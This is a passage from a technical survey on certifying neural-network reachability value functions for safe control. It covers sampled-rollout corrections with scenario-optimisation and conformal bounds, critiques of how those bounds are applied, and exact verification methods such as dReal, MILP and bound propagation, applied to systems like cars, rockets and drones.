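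A simpler way to get a cautious network is to train DeepReach as usual and raise its threshold afterwards. *ConDR* compares the two approaches by adjusting each network's threshold until the network labels at most 1% of the unsafe states safe, and then measuring the volume it labels unsafe. On Air3D, where the true unsafe volume is 8.63%, ConDR labels 8.82% unsafe and DeepReach 9.00%. On Air6D, where the true volume is 7.36%, ConDR labels 7.63% unsafe and DeepReach 7.60%, so ConDR's boundary is no better placed there. The comparison doesn't test limits below 1%, although ConDR reaches 0.09% and 0.06% without any adjustment. In the filter tests on Air3D, DeepReach and MADR needed a threshold of at least 0.03 to avoid all collisions, and they then intervened 60% to 80% more often than ConDR did with a threshold of zero.

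## Correcting a learned safe set with sampled trajectories

Adjusting a threshold until the network labels at most 1% of unsafe states safe requires a reference solution, which is rarely available for high-dimensional systems. Simulation can be used instead. If the induced policy fails from a state that the network labels safe, the threshold is too low, whether a value error or a policy error caused the failure. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) uses this idea to correct the safe set with a statistical guarantee. Many of the recovered volumes in earlier sections come from such tests.

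### The highest value among the failures

For a starting state x, let J(x) be the smallest l along a rollout of length T under the induced policy. The rollout fails if J(x) ≤ 0. The correction level δ is the highest learned value among all states from which the rollout fails:

δ = max { V_θ(x, T) : J(x) ≤ 0 }.

Without a disturbance, every state with a learned value above δ is safe:

1. If V_θ(x, T) > δ, the rollout from x succeeds, because no failing state has a value that high. So J(x) > 0.
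2. The true value is the best result of any control signal, so V(x, T) ≥ J(x).
3. Therefore V(x, T) > 0.

The proof does not use the Hamilton–Jacobi inequality, so the correction works for a value function from any source.

In the earlier braking-car example, the network learned the value function for brakes of 8 m/s² instead of 5, with speeds up to 10 m/s. The learned value is then p − v²/16, and the induced policy brakes fully but fails whenever p ≤ v²/10. The failing state with the highest learned value is at 10 m and 10 m/s, so δ = 10 − 6.25 = 3.75. This is the largest error at any state, and the correction applies it to every state. At 10 m/s, the correction moves the boundary from 6.25 m to 10 m, which is exactly right. At 4 m/s, it moves the boundary from 1 m to 4.75 m, although the car can stop in 1.6 m.

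Policy errors also raise δ. If the learned controller crashes from a safe state, δ is at least the learned value there, even if that value is correct. The correction doesn't repair the controller. For example, the method in *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) subtracts δ from the learned value, which leaves the value's gradient unchanged.

### Estimating δ from random states

Finding the exact δ would require a search over all states, and neither V_θ nor J has a shape that makes such a search reliable. Lin and Bansal use scenario optimisation instead. This method replaces a condition on every possible case with the same condition on randomly drawn cases, and it bounds the share of all cases that violate the result. Their algorithm starts with δ = −∞ and repeats these steps:

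1. Draw N states uniformly from those with a learned value above δ, and simulate the induced policy from each.
2. If any rollout fails, raise δ to the highest learned value among the failing states and return to the first step with new samples.
3. If no rollout fails, stop.

If the algorithm stops and

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1),

then with probability at least 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the states above δ are unsafe. Lin and Bansal choose ε = 10⁻³ and β = 10⁻¹⁶. The logarithm of 10¹⁶ is 36.84, so N must be at least 2,000 · 37.84, or 75,683 after rounding up. A small β requires few extra samples, since going from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹⁶ multiplies N by less than five. Dividing ε by ten multiplies N by ten.

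This formula requires about twice as many samples as a single test of a set chosen in advance. If more than a fraction ε of such a set fails, the chance that N independent samples all succeed is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. For ε = 10⁻³, this bound reaches β = 10⁻¹⁶ at N = 36,823. At the formula's N = 75,683, it is about 10⁻³³.

The extra room matters because the algorithm tests several sets and stops at the first batch with no failures. Lin and Bansal apply the scenario theorem only to that last batch, which doesn't account for how it was selected. A union bound does, by adding up the chances of error over all rounds. The algorithm usually stops after three or four rounds, so the total is still around 10⁻³³ to 10⁻³², far below the stated bound of 10⁻¹⁶. This argument requires fresh samples in each round, which the algorithm draws. If the algorithm reaches its maximum number of rounds with failures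 still occurring, the theorem gives no guarantee.

### How much of the safe set remains

Lin and Bansal first tested the correction on a deliberately undertrained network. The system's state is the position and heading of a car that drives at constant speed and must avoid a circle of radius 0.25 m. They trained DeepReach for 8,000 epochs instead of 100,000, and the unsafe region it learned was too small for some headings. The correction algorithm stopped after four rounds with δ = 0.3728, and on the plotted cross-sections the corrected unsafe region contained all of the true one. Of a million new samples from the corrected safe set, three failed.

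The network's errors were concentrated near one heading, but the correction enlarged the unsafe region at every heading. Lin and Bansal therefore trained a second network for an hour on the results of a million rollouts to predict how badly each state would fail. They sorted the states into ten bins by this prediction and ran the algorithm separately in each. This kept the states with large errors from determining the correction for the others, and the certified safe volume grew by 35%. Each round needs ten times as many rollouts, but the violation rate is at most ε within each bin, not just on average over all of them. Lin and Bansal note that the gain depends heavily on how the bins divide the state space, and they used a single δ in their other tests.

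A fully trained network for the same car had δ = −0.0016. Because this level is below zero, the correction enlarged the learned safe set, which had been slightly too small. For three cars with nine state variables in total, however, the correction removed 26% of the learned safe set. The failure rate in the remaining set was 5 in a million, 200 times lower than the certificate allowed.

### Accepting some failures

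A single bad state can raise δ a lot, and the algorithm is more likely to find one when it draws more samples. Increasing N therefore lets the algorithm certify a smaller set at a stricter ε, but not a larger set at the same ε. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) removed this restriction by allowing some rollouts to fail.

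The user fixes a level δ, draws N states above it and counts the failures, k. The certified violation rate is the smallest ε for which

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples from N. The sum is the probability of at most k failures if each sample fails with probability ε. If this probability is tiny, the true failure rate is almost certainly below ε. With k = 0, the condition reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β.

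In Lin and Bansal's three-car example, 731 of 3,684,118 rollouts failed, an observed rate of 0.0198%. With β = 0.1, the condition gives ε = 0.021%, so at least 99.979% of the set is safe. With β = 10⁻¹⁶, ε rises only to 0.0265%, because so many samples leave little uncertainty. If no rollouts had failed, the same N and β = 10⁻¹⁶ would have certified 99.999% of the set as safe.

Allowing some failures can recover a lot of volume. On the three-car problem, the largest set without observed failures filled 0.56 of the state space, with a certified safety of 99.999%. Lowering the certified safety to 99.974% increased the volume to 0.81, but the bound on the violation rate is 26 times higher. Because the larger set contains the smaller one, nearly all the additional failures lie in the quarter of the state space that was added, where the certificate allows up to about 0.08% of the states to be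 unsafe.

### The same bound from conformal prediction

Lin and Bansal also derive the bound from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's predictions into ranges that contain the true outcome with a chosen probability. The split version of the method sets the width of these ranges using calibration data held out from training. Here, each calibration state x gets the score −J(x), and a score of zero or more is a failure.

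Suppose the program sorts the N scores from lowest to highest. If there are no ties, the score of a new random state is equally likely to land in any of the N + 1 places among them, so it exceeds the (N − k)th lowest with probability (k + 1)/(N + 1). If exactly k rollouts failed, the (N − k)th lowest score belongs to a successful rollout, so every state with a score no higher than this succeeds. This suggests an average safe fraction of at least (N − k)/(N + 1), which is 99.980% in the example.

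The fraction of states that score no higher than the (N − k)th lowest sample varies between calibration sets, so an average over many sets does not describe a particular one. If the score is continuous and k is chosen in advance, this fraction has the distribution Beta(N − k, k + 1). In the example, the fraction exceeds 99.979%, the same figure as before, for 90% of calibration sets.

The two figures agree because both methods use the same score, the (N − k)th lowest in the sample. Let c be the score that a fraction ε of all states exceed. The (N − k)th lowest sample score is below c exactly when at most k samples score above c. Each sample scores above c independently with probability ε, so the probability that at most k do is the binomial sum in the condition above. Scenario optimisation discards the k highest scores and takes the smallest upper bound on the rest, which is also the (N −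 k)th lowest score.

### Which numbers have to be fixed in advance

Both derivations assume that the user chooses k before drawing the samples. Lin and Bansal instead set the conformal error level to (k + 1)/(N + 1) after counting the failures. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, point out that this undermines the scenario argument, and they fix the number of discarded samples beforehand when deriving the link between the two methods. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, make the corresponding objection to the conformal argument and conclude that this argument gives no valid safety guarantee.

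Coppola and Mazo explain the problem using a calibration set of two rollouts. In a numerical version of their example, the true failure rate is 60%, and the conformal method predicts "safe" if at least one rollout succeeds and "safe or unsafe" if both fail. The theory guarantees that, with a probability of at least 25%, the prediction will be right for at least half of all new states. This guarantee holds because both rollouts fail 36% of the time and "safe or unsafe" is always right. But the prediction "safe" is right for only 40% of new states, so a user who took it as evidence of a failure rate below 50% would always be wrong.

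The objection invalidates the derivation, but the numbers still hold. If the set is fixed and the samples are new, the binomial condition is valid with the observed k. It gives the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, which Coppola and Mazo recommend for this purpose. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) calls the same procedure the holdout method. Its argument relies only on the fact that the number of failures in N independent trials follows a binomial distribution, so it doesn't use score rankings.

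Dietrich and colleagues also calculate how much the bound loosens when a conformal argument is made valid for an observed k. The argument needs a union bound over all N + 1 possible values of k, which replaces β with β/(N + 1). In their test on a chaotic oscillator with β = 10⁻⁹, this raised the average bound from 2.26% to 2.80% with 1,500 samples and from 0.73% to 0.84% with 15,000. In the example with 731 failures and β = 10⁻¹⁶, it would raise ε from 0.0265% to 0.0280%. The increase is small in practice, but the holdout method is simpler and gives a tighter bound.

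The level δ raises a similar issue. The binomial condition applies to one set chosen before the test, but a user will usually want to try many levels and keep the largest set that passes. If each of 20 unsafe sets had a 10% chance of passing by luck in its own independent test, the chance that at least one would pass would be 88%. An easy correction is to divide β by the number of levels, which must be fixed beforehand. With 1,000 levels and the β = 10⁻¹⁶ that Lin and Bansal use, this raises ε in the example only from 0.0265% to 0.0272%. At β = 0.1, however, omitting the correction can make the certificate meaningless. Another easy remedy is to choose δ with one batch of samples and certify it with a new one.

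### Retraining on the rollout results

A threshold can separate safe from unsafe states only if the learned values rank them in roughly the right order. The ideal ranking is J itself, since the induced policy is safe from every state with J > 0 and fails from all others. Lin and Bansal therefore retrain the value network on simulated values of J, a step they call outlier adjustment. The original network still defines the policy, and the retrained one only determines which states are labeled safe.

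The retraining loss is a squared error with weight 1 where the network's value is too high and 0.001 where it is too low, so training concentrates on the states that would otherwise raise the threshold. To limit overfitting, Lin and Bansal keep the version of the network with the lowest δ on a separate validation set. The table shows the volume they certified at 99.99% safety with β = 10⁻¹⁶.

| System | State variables | Before retraining | After retraining |
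|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

In the last problem, the rocket must reach the landing zone without dropping below it or entering the 100 m high no-go zone beside it. Before retraining, no threshold gave a set with the required safety, because too many states failed even among those with the best predicted values. Retraining made a fifth of the state space usable without changing the controller.

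In the simpler rocket problem, much of the gain came from states in the lower left of the training region. Rollouts from there left the region through the bottom, so the values depended on states the network had never trained on. The original network had underrated these starting states, but its values were still in the right order, and the policy based on them landed the rocket. Lin and Bansal point out that grid solvers have the same problem whenever good trajectories leave the region they cover.

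### Average states and boundary states

The violation rate is an average over states drawn uniformly from the certified set, but a safety filter intervenes near the set's boundary. If 1% of the certified set lies in the band where the filter takes over, then with ε = 10⁻³, up to a tenth of that band could be unsafe. The chance of at least one failure also grows with the number of interventions. If 1,000 interventions started from independent random states with a failure rate of exactly 10⁻³, that chance would be 63%.

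In high dimensions, uniform test samples miss important regions just as uniform training samples do. With 13 variables, a batch of 75,683 uniform samples has a 95% chance of missing an unsafe box that spans a third of each variable's range. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) likewise points out that a conformal set of reachable states can have the guaranteed coverage and still miss a separate region of low probability.

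Sampling from the states that the system will visit in use would give a more relevant guarantee, but those states depend on the filter. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) faced this problem in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, using a system with ten state variables in which a car has to overtake one vehicle and avoid another. They trained five value functions with reinforcement learning and measured how much each overestimated the result of its own policy. They then subtracted a high quantile of these overestimates from the learned value, so that the filter took over earlier.

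Crashes occurred in 22% of 50 trials with the value function that had the largest safety margin, 2.37, but in only 2% with the one that had the smallest, 0.87. The nominal controller alone crashed in 46%. The larger margin probably did worse because it triggers the safe policy far from danger, in states that were rare in that policy's training. Poor training may also have contributed, since a large margin is a sign of an inaccurate value function.

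Tabbara and colleagues therefore add a second test that runs the complete filtered system from starting states drawn from the deployment distribution and counts failures. This measures the failure rate a user would see, including how the filter changes which states the system visits. They set the conformal error level from the observed k, as Lin and Bansal did, so the test is also valid only with the binomial bound. Even with that bound, 50 trials show little, since one failure in 50 shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 9.1%.

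In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) move part of the sampling on board. In their simulated race between two drones, with 12 state variables, the program first computes a cautious global set from which the learned policy should overtake safely. When the drone is outside this set, the program finds the nearest point on its boundary and draws 158 states from a ball around that point. If a rollout from any of these states fails, the program shrinks the ball to exclude the failure and tests it again with new samples. The learned policy stays in control if the drone is inside a ball that passed; otherwise, an online planner takes over.

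This puts the samples where the decision is made, but the time available limits their number. With 158 samples, Smith and colleagues certify a violation rate of 10%, a hundred times the rate that Lin and Bansal allowed in 2022. A full decision still took 126 milliseconds on average, longer than the 100-millisecond control step. Another weakness is that the global set relies on separate bounds for how far nearby trajectories drift apart at each of 30 time steps. The scenario formula requires about 740 samples for all 30 bounds to hold at once. Smith and colleagues state that their violation rates apply to the sampling distributions, not to the states the drone meets in flight. They leave a guarantee for the whole procedure to future work.

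Reweighting the samples is another option. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) notes that weighted conformal prediction can correct for a change of distribution if the ratio of new to old probabilities is known. This ratio is hard to obtain for a safety filter because it depends on the nominal controller, the surroundings and the filter itself.

### Model errors and opponents

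More samples cannot correct an error in the simulator. If the simulated brakes deliver 5 m/s² and the real ones 4.9, every state at 10 m/s and between 10 m and 10.2 m from the obstacle passes the test in simulation but leads to a crash in reality.

The second step of the proof fails when there is an opponent, because a rollout against a disturbance weaker than the worst case can succeed from an unsafe state, as in the earlier example of the road with an unknown slope. A test against a learned opponent therefore certifies the policy only against that opponent. The systems in the two Lin and Bansal papers have no disturbances, and both papers leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

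Random disturbances are easier to include. Dietrich and colleagues draw the starting state and the disturbance together, so each rollout is an independent sample of both. The binomial bound then applies to the probability of failure under random disturbances, but a rare, harmful gust contributes to that probability only in proportion to how likely it is.

For worst-case disturbances, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, return to the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. They take a fixed controller π that acts on an estimate of the state, x + e, where e is a bounded sensing error. The controller no longer has a choice to optimise, so both the disturbance and the sensing error act as opponents:

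H = min over d and e of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e), d).

If π is a neural network, finding this minimum exactly may be too hard. In that case, Lin and colleagues use verification software to bound the network's outputs and let the opponent choose any control within those bounds. This can only lower H, so if the equation is solved exactly, the resulting safe set contains no unsafe states, though it may be too small. They apply the method to a taxiing aircraft, which has three state variables and steers by camera, and to a rover with a neural controller. The guarantee covers every state and every allowed disturbance, but obtaining it requires solving the equation again, which is subject to the computational limits that led to learned value functions.

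## Exact verification of learned value functions

A small fraction of the certified set can still be unsafe even if every sampled state passes the test. Exact verification aims to prove that the required inequality holds at every state in a region. Because programs cannot check infinitely many states one at a time, they search for a counterexample, a state that violates the inequality, and rule out whole parts of the region at once. If they rule out every part, the inequality holds throughout the region.

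The strength of the guarantee depends on which inequality is proved. A bound on the residual at every state and time limits the error of the learned values through the comparison bound ρ₁ + ρ₂τ. For safety alone, it is enough to prove that the system never leaves the set the network labels safe. A still weaker proof covers only a small ball of states around the current one.

### Discarding a whole region

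Suppose a program has to prove that |H| ≤ 0.3 for the braking car's function V = p − v²/10, at all speeds from 0 to 10 m/s. Under full braking, H = −v + (v/5) · 5, which is zero. Interval arithmetic, the simplest tool, replaces each quantity with its range. For speeds between 9 and 10 m/s, the first term lies between −10 and −9 and the second between 9 and 10, so the computed sum lies between −1 and 1. This range is too wide because the method treats the two terms as independent. Halving the range of speeds halves the width of the result. Halving the full range six times gives 64 pieces, each about 0.16 m/s wide, and the computed range of H on every piece is then within the bound, which completes the proof.

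The solver dReal works with intervals in a similar way. It is a satisfiability-modulo-theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether any values of the variables satisfy a logical formula. The formula might be "the residual at x and τ exceeds 0.3", and may contain sines and exponentials. No algorithm can decide every exact question of this kind, so dReal allows a tolerance δ. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no state satisfies the formula. Otherwise it returns a state that satisfies the formula to within δ. With δ = 0.001, that state might have a residual of 0.2995 and so not be a real counterexample. Such an error can cause unnecessary retraining, but it cannot produce a false certificate.

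Linear bound propagation keeps more information than intervals do because it bounds each quantity from above and below by linear functions of the inputs. In the car example, −v and v remain linear functions of v and cancel, so a single piece is enough. For a network, the method encloses each neuron's activation function between two straight lines over the current region and carries these lines through the layers. The lines fit better in smaller regions, so verifiers combine the method with branch and bound. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) gives a typical algorithm for proving that a quantity is never negative. The algorithm computes a lower and an upper bound on the quantity over each box. If every lower bound is at least zero, the proof is complete, and if an upper bound is negative, that box contains a violation. Otherwise, the algorithm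 splits the undecided boxes along their longest side and repeats the test.

Residuals also contain the network's slopes, and each slope is a product with one factor per layer. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, bound such products with a device called McCormick relaxation. If a ≥ a₀ and b ≥ b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) ≥ 0, and so

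ab ≥ a₀b + b₀a − a₀b₀.

The right-hand side is linear in a and b, so the bounds stay linear from layer to layer. Vertovec and colleagues apply these bounds to control barrier functions, which require H plus an increasing function of the learned value to be nonnegative everywhere in the safe set. Their method accepts a wide range of activation functions, whereas earlier branch-and-bound methods for barrier functions worked only with ReLU networks. It also verified larger networks than SMT-based methods could.

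### A bound on the residual everywhere

CARe, the method of Solanki and colleagues, puts two questions to dReal about a trained network:

- Is there a state x with |V_θ(x, 0) − l(x)| > ρ₁?
- Is there a state x and a time to go τ with |∂V_θ/∂τ − min{0, H}| > ρ₂?

The program writes the network and its slopes as explicit formulas, splits the questions into parallel searches, and stops them all when one finds a counterexample. It then retrains the network, drawing 10% of the samples near the counterexample, and repeats the search. Computer scientists call this alternation between search and retraining counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

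If no search finds a counterexample, V_θ is within b = ρ₁ + ρ₂T of the true value. When l describes a failure set, every state with V_θ > b is certainly safe and every state with V_θ ≤ −b is certainly unsafe. The true boundary lies in the band between these two sets.

Solanki and colleagues report one test, on a double integrator with a horizon of one second. They compute the states that the system can reach from a disc around the origin, so l = x₁² + x₂² − 0.5, where x₁ is the position and x₂ the velocity. The network has one hidden layer of 16 sine neurons, preceded by a layer that also supplies powers of the inputs, such as squares. In each new round, they try to tighten the last certified bound by 10%.

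| Round | Error bound b | Training | dReal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 837 s | 1,367 s | Certified |
| 2 | 0.270 | – | 22 s | Counterexample |
| 3 | 0.270 | 181 s | 2,735 s | Certified |
| 4 | 0.243 | – | 5,537 s | Certified |
| 5 | 0.2187 | – | 237 s | Counterexample |

After the fifth round, further training could not bring even the sampled loss below the target, so 0.243 is the best certified bound. The obstacle at that point was the network or its training, not the solver. dReal found both counterexamples within four minutes, but the proofs took 23 to 92 minutes because a proof must cover every state.

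An error of 0.243 is large for this problem. The function l never falls below −0.5, so the certified error is almost half the depth of the set. The states with V ≤ c are those the system can reach from the disc where l ≤ c. Even with a perfect network, the inner set would therefore be what the system can reach from a disc of radius 0.51, and the outer set what it can reach from a disc of radius 0.86. The true radius is 0.71. If the network's values were too high by the full 0.243, the inner set would shrink to what the system can reach from a disc of radius 0.12. (A figure caption in the paper gives the true radius as 0.25. An accurate network would then have no inner set at all, because l would never fall below −0.06.)

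CARe's bound also grows with the horizon. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this growth by certifying a discounted value function W. Instead of recording the smallest l, W adds up a running cost h that is negative inside a target and zero elsewhere. Cost incurred s seconds ahead counts with a weight of e^(−ks), where k is the discount rate. The controller minimises the total, so a negative value means that it can reach the target. Without a time limit, W satisfies

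kW = min over u of { h + ∇W · f }.

Adding a constant c to W changes the left side by kc and leaves the right side unchanged. Therefore, if the residual is at most ρ everywhere, the value error is at most ρ/k, however long the horizon.

Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues also derive a bound from the error in a single time step of the Bellman equation, the usual training signal in reinforcement learning. With k = 1 per second and steps of 0.05 s, the value error can be about 20 times the one-step error. But a residual acts for only 0.05 s in one step, so the one-step error is also about 20 times smaller and the two bounds are similar. The one-step version is harder to check because the solver must also follow the motion under the best control during the step.

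The test is again a double integrator, with accelerations between −1 and 1 and a target band of positions within 0.5 of zero. Position and velocity both range from −2.5 to 2.5. dReal proved a residual bound of 0.1 for a network with two hidden layers of 40 sine neurons, but the paper gives no solver time. The network differed from a numerical solution by about 0.01, so the certified bound is roughly ten times the observed error.

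The outer set, the states with a learned value of at most 0.1, is the whole box, because the true value is never positive. This matches the true set, since this controller can reach the band from anywhere given enough time. The inner set, where the learned value is below −0.1, is more informative, but discounting limits it. The cost is never below −0.5, so a state that needs t seconds to reach the band has a true value of at least −0.5e^(−t). With an accurate network, the inner set therefore contains only states that reach the band within about 1.6 seconds.

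The proof also has a gap at the edge of the box. The residual bound guarantees the value only if the relevant trajectories stay inside the box, but a system at position 2.5 with an outward velocity of 1 leaves immediately, whatever the controller does. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues make such an assumption for the one-step version but not for the version they tested. CARe's bound needs the same assumption for states near the edge of its region.

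### Proving that the system stays inside

A learned safe set can be valid even if the learned values are inaccurate. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, therefore don't verify the value equation, which a network almost never satisfies exactly. They fix a control policy and prove two properties for every state x, where x⁺ is the state one time step later:

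- If V_θ(x) > 0, then l(x) > 0.
- If V_θ(x) > 0, then V_θ(x⁺) > 0.

(Their sign convention is the reverse.) The first property excludes failure states from the safe set, and the second keeps the system inside that set at every later step, with no time limit.

For the braking car, the cautious function p − v²/8 puts the boundary at 12.5 m instead of 10 m when the speed is 10 m/s. Under full braking, its value changes at the rate −v + 1.25v = 0.25v, so it never falls and the car stays in the set. The function p − v²/16, from the earlier example of overestimated brakes, fails the test. Errors on the cautious side therefore don't invalidate the proof, but the proof doesn't show how many safe states the set leaves out.

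Yang and colleagues use ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, so the search for a counterexample becomes a mixed-integer linear programme (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Each ReLU neuron has one such variable, which records whether it is on or off. Once these variables are fixed, the remaining problem is linear. The second property involves the value network twice, at x and at x⁺, and for nonlinear systems also a network that approximates the dynamics. Each network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons, so the nonlinear case has 192 on-off variables and up to 2¹⁹² combinations. Linear bound propagation determines in advance whether some neurons are on or off, and branch and bound rules out many combinations without checking each one.

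Activation pattern alignment reduces the number of combinations during training. It compares each training state with a slightly perturbed copy and penalises neurons that are on for one and off for the other, so neighbouring states tend to share a pattern. This cut the number of linear pieces by a factor of about four for the value networks and five for the dynamics networks. In a lane-keeping task, it shortened the final proof from 202 to 1.4 seconds. For a planar quadrotor, the proof took 2.9 seconds with the penalty and exceeded the two-hour limit without it. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, gave faster proofs on three of the nine test tasks but a much slower one on the quadrotor.

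Training has three stages:

1. Pre-training reduces the error in a discounted version of the value equation, with the alignment penalty added.
2. Adversarial training uses gradients to search for counterexamples from 1,000 states at a time and adjusts the network to remove them. Ordinary gradient search tends to get stuck at the edge of the safe set, so the method turns the search direction along the edge.
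3. When this search stops finding counterexamples, the MILP solver looks for any that remain. If it finds one, training returns to the second stage.

Training on counterexamples alone tends to shrink the safe set, because a network that labels every state unsafe has no counterexamples. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues include a term that favours adding states from which the system satisfies the constraint and enters the safe set in one step. Without this term, the safe set vanished for a robot arm and kept only 1.4% of the safe states for a cart balancing a pole.

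The nine tasks form a benchmark called Cersyve-9. The last column of the table gives the share of safe states that the verified set contains. A state counts as safe if the same policy, starting from that state, avoids failure for 100 steps. All runs used an eight-core desktop processor.

| Task | State variables | Dynamics | Training after stage 1 | Final proof | Safe states kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
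| Double integrator | 2 | Linear | 29 s | 0.5 s | 94% |
| Pendulum | 2 | Nonlinear | 31 s | 3.9 s | 96% |
| Unicycle | 3 | Nonlinear | 175 s | 11.6 s | 91% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | Linear | 185 s | 1.4 s | 75% |
| Planar quadrotor | 4 | Nonlinear | 55 s | 2.9 s | 91% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Nonlinear | 83 s | 171.5 s | 40% |
| Point mass | 4 | Nonlinear | 322 s | 48.2 s | 59% |
| Robot dog | 5 | Nonlinear | 334 s | 311.9 s | 87% |
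| Robot arm | 6 | Linear | 854 s | 5.5 s | 40% |

The number of state variables alone does not predict proof time well. The six-variable arm has linear dynamics, and its final proof took 5.5 seconds, while the four-variable cart-pole's took almost three minutes. But the arm was harder to train and needed 15 calls to the solver before a proof succeeded.

For the nonlinear tasks, the proof covers the fitted networks, not the original equations of motion. Yang and colleagues leave the fitted model's error to future work, so a robot that behaves slightly differently from the model could still leave the safe set. The proofs also assume no disturbance and do not cover what happens between time steps. On a new task, the method may also fail because the solver runs out of time or the safe set shrinks to nothing.

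*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* later included problems from Cersyve. Where a counterexample existed, most of the tools with listed times found one in under 20 seconds. On two problems without a counterexample, three tools completed a proof in 8 to 18 seconds, but others that had quickly found counterexamples elsewhere did not finish.

### One ball of states at a time

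While a robot is operating, the main question is whether its current state is safe. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, certify a small ball around that state for a reach-avoid problem. The certificate uses only the learned policy, not the learned value function.

The program simulates the policy from the centre of the ball without a disturbance and records the controls. It then bounds how far any other trajectory can drift from this one if it starts in the ball, uses the same controls and meets the worst disturbance. Let R be the radius of the ball and D the largest disturbance. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of one time step, meaning that a step multiplies the distance between two states by at most L, and let L_d be the same constant for the disturbance. After t steps the drift is at most

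Δ_t = LᵗR + (1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹) L_d D.

Let the function g be positive inside the goal, and the function l be positive while the constraints hold. The program subtracts from each function the most it can change over a distance Δ_t. If the reduced g is positive at some step, and the reduced l is positive at every step up to that one, the whole ball reaches the goal safely.

The drift bound can grow much faster than the true drift. For motion along one axis in steps of 0.1 s, L is about 1.051. Even without a disturbance, the bound for a ball of radius 0.01 is then 0.12 after five seconds and 1.5 after ten, while the true drift is at most 0.05 and 0.10 at those times. Replaying fixed controls makes the method more conservative still, because the policy cannot react to a disturbance.

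The second certificate of Li and colleagues replaces the growing ball with a tighter set, described by linear bounds on the dynamics at each step. It finds the lowest values of g and l over this set with second-order cone programming, a type of convex optimisation. This takes longer but is usually less conservative. The computation for both certificates grows only polynomially with the number of state variables and time steps. Both ran ten times a second in a drone race with 12 state variables and a highway overtaking problem with ten.

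*Closing the Loop* (2026) addresses a similar loss of information in a branch-and-bound verifier for systems with neural controllers. Its faster mode encloses the possible states in a new box at each step, which discards the relationships between variables. Its tighter mode bounds later states with linear functions of the initial state and all disturbances so far. For the linear motion above, these bounds would reproduce the true drift.

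The number of certified balls needed to cover a whole region again grows exponentially with the dimension. In 12 dimensions, covering the region would take at least 3 × 10¹⁵ balls with a diameter of a tenth of each variable's range. At ten checks a second, one machine would take about ten million years to check them all.

### Why the certified systems are small

The four methods prove different things, so the number of state variables alone does not rank them.

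| Work | What it proves | Dynamics | Network | State variables tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solanki and colleagues (CARe) | Value error over a finite horizon | Continuous time, nonlinear, disturbances allowed | 16 sine neurons | 2 |
| Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues | Error of a discounted value | Continuous time, nonlinear, no disturbance | 80 sine neurons | 2 |
| Yang and colleagues | A fixed policy never leaves the safe set | Discrete time, linear or fitted by a network, no disturbance | 64 ReLU neurons, plus 64 for fitted dynamics | 2 to 6 |
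| Li and colleagues | One ball of states reaches the goal safely | Discrete time, nonlinear, disturbances allowed | Any size | 10 and 12 |

Only the first three certify a set learned for a whole region, and all have been applied only to systems with six or fewer variables. Grid solvers can already handle most of these systems, although their solutions are not guaranteed to be conservative. DeepReach and its successors, by contrast, have been trained on systems with 13 and 40 variables.

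One reason is that the number of regions to check, like the number of grid points, can grow exponentially with the number of variables. If each axis had to be split into 64 pieces, as in the car example, two variables would require 4,096 boxes, six would require 69 billion and 13 would require 3 × 10²³. Tight bounds and selective splitting reduce these numbers, but the growth is still exponential in the worst case.

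Larger networks are also harder to verify. The original DeepReach network has 1,536 neurons, almost a hundred times as many as CARe's. Solanki and colleagues write that dReal limits the network size in practice, because each added neuron or layer complicates the formula. In a MILP, each added ReLU neuron can double the number of combinations. But smaller networks may be too inaccurate to certify, as the fifth round of the CARe test suggests.

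Verification can also fail because the trained network lacks the property being checked. Where the true value function has a valley, as in the pillar example, a smooth network's residual stays large, so no solver can certify that it is small. The conditions of Yang and colleagues avoid this problem, but a single counterexample still makes the proof fail. Yang and colleagues found that counterexamples become extremely sparse as the number of variables grows, which makes them hard to find and remove.

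The linear bounds of Vertovec and colleagues may allow larger networks to be verified, since a GPU can compute the bounds for many regions in parallel. But the conditions for a barrier function depend only on the state. For a finite-horizon value function, the verifier would also have to bound the slope along τ and split regions along time as well as state.

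## Learning regions of attraction with Zubov's equation

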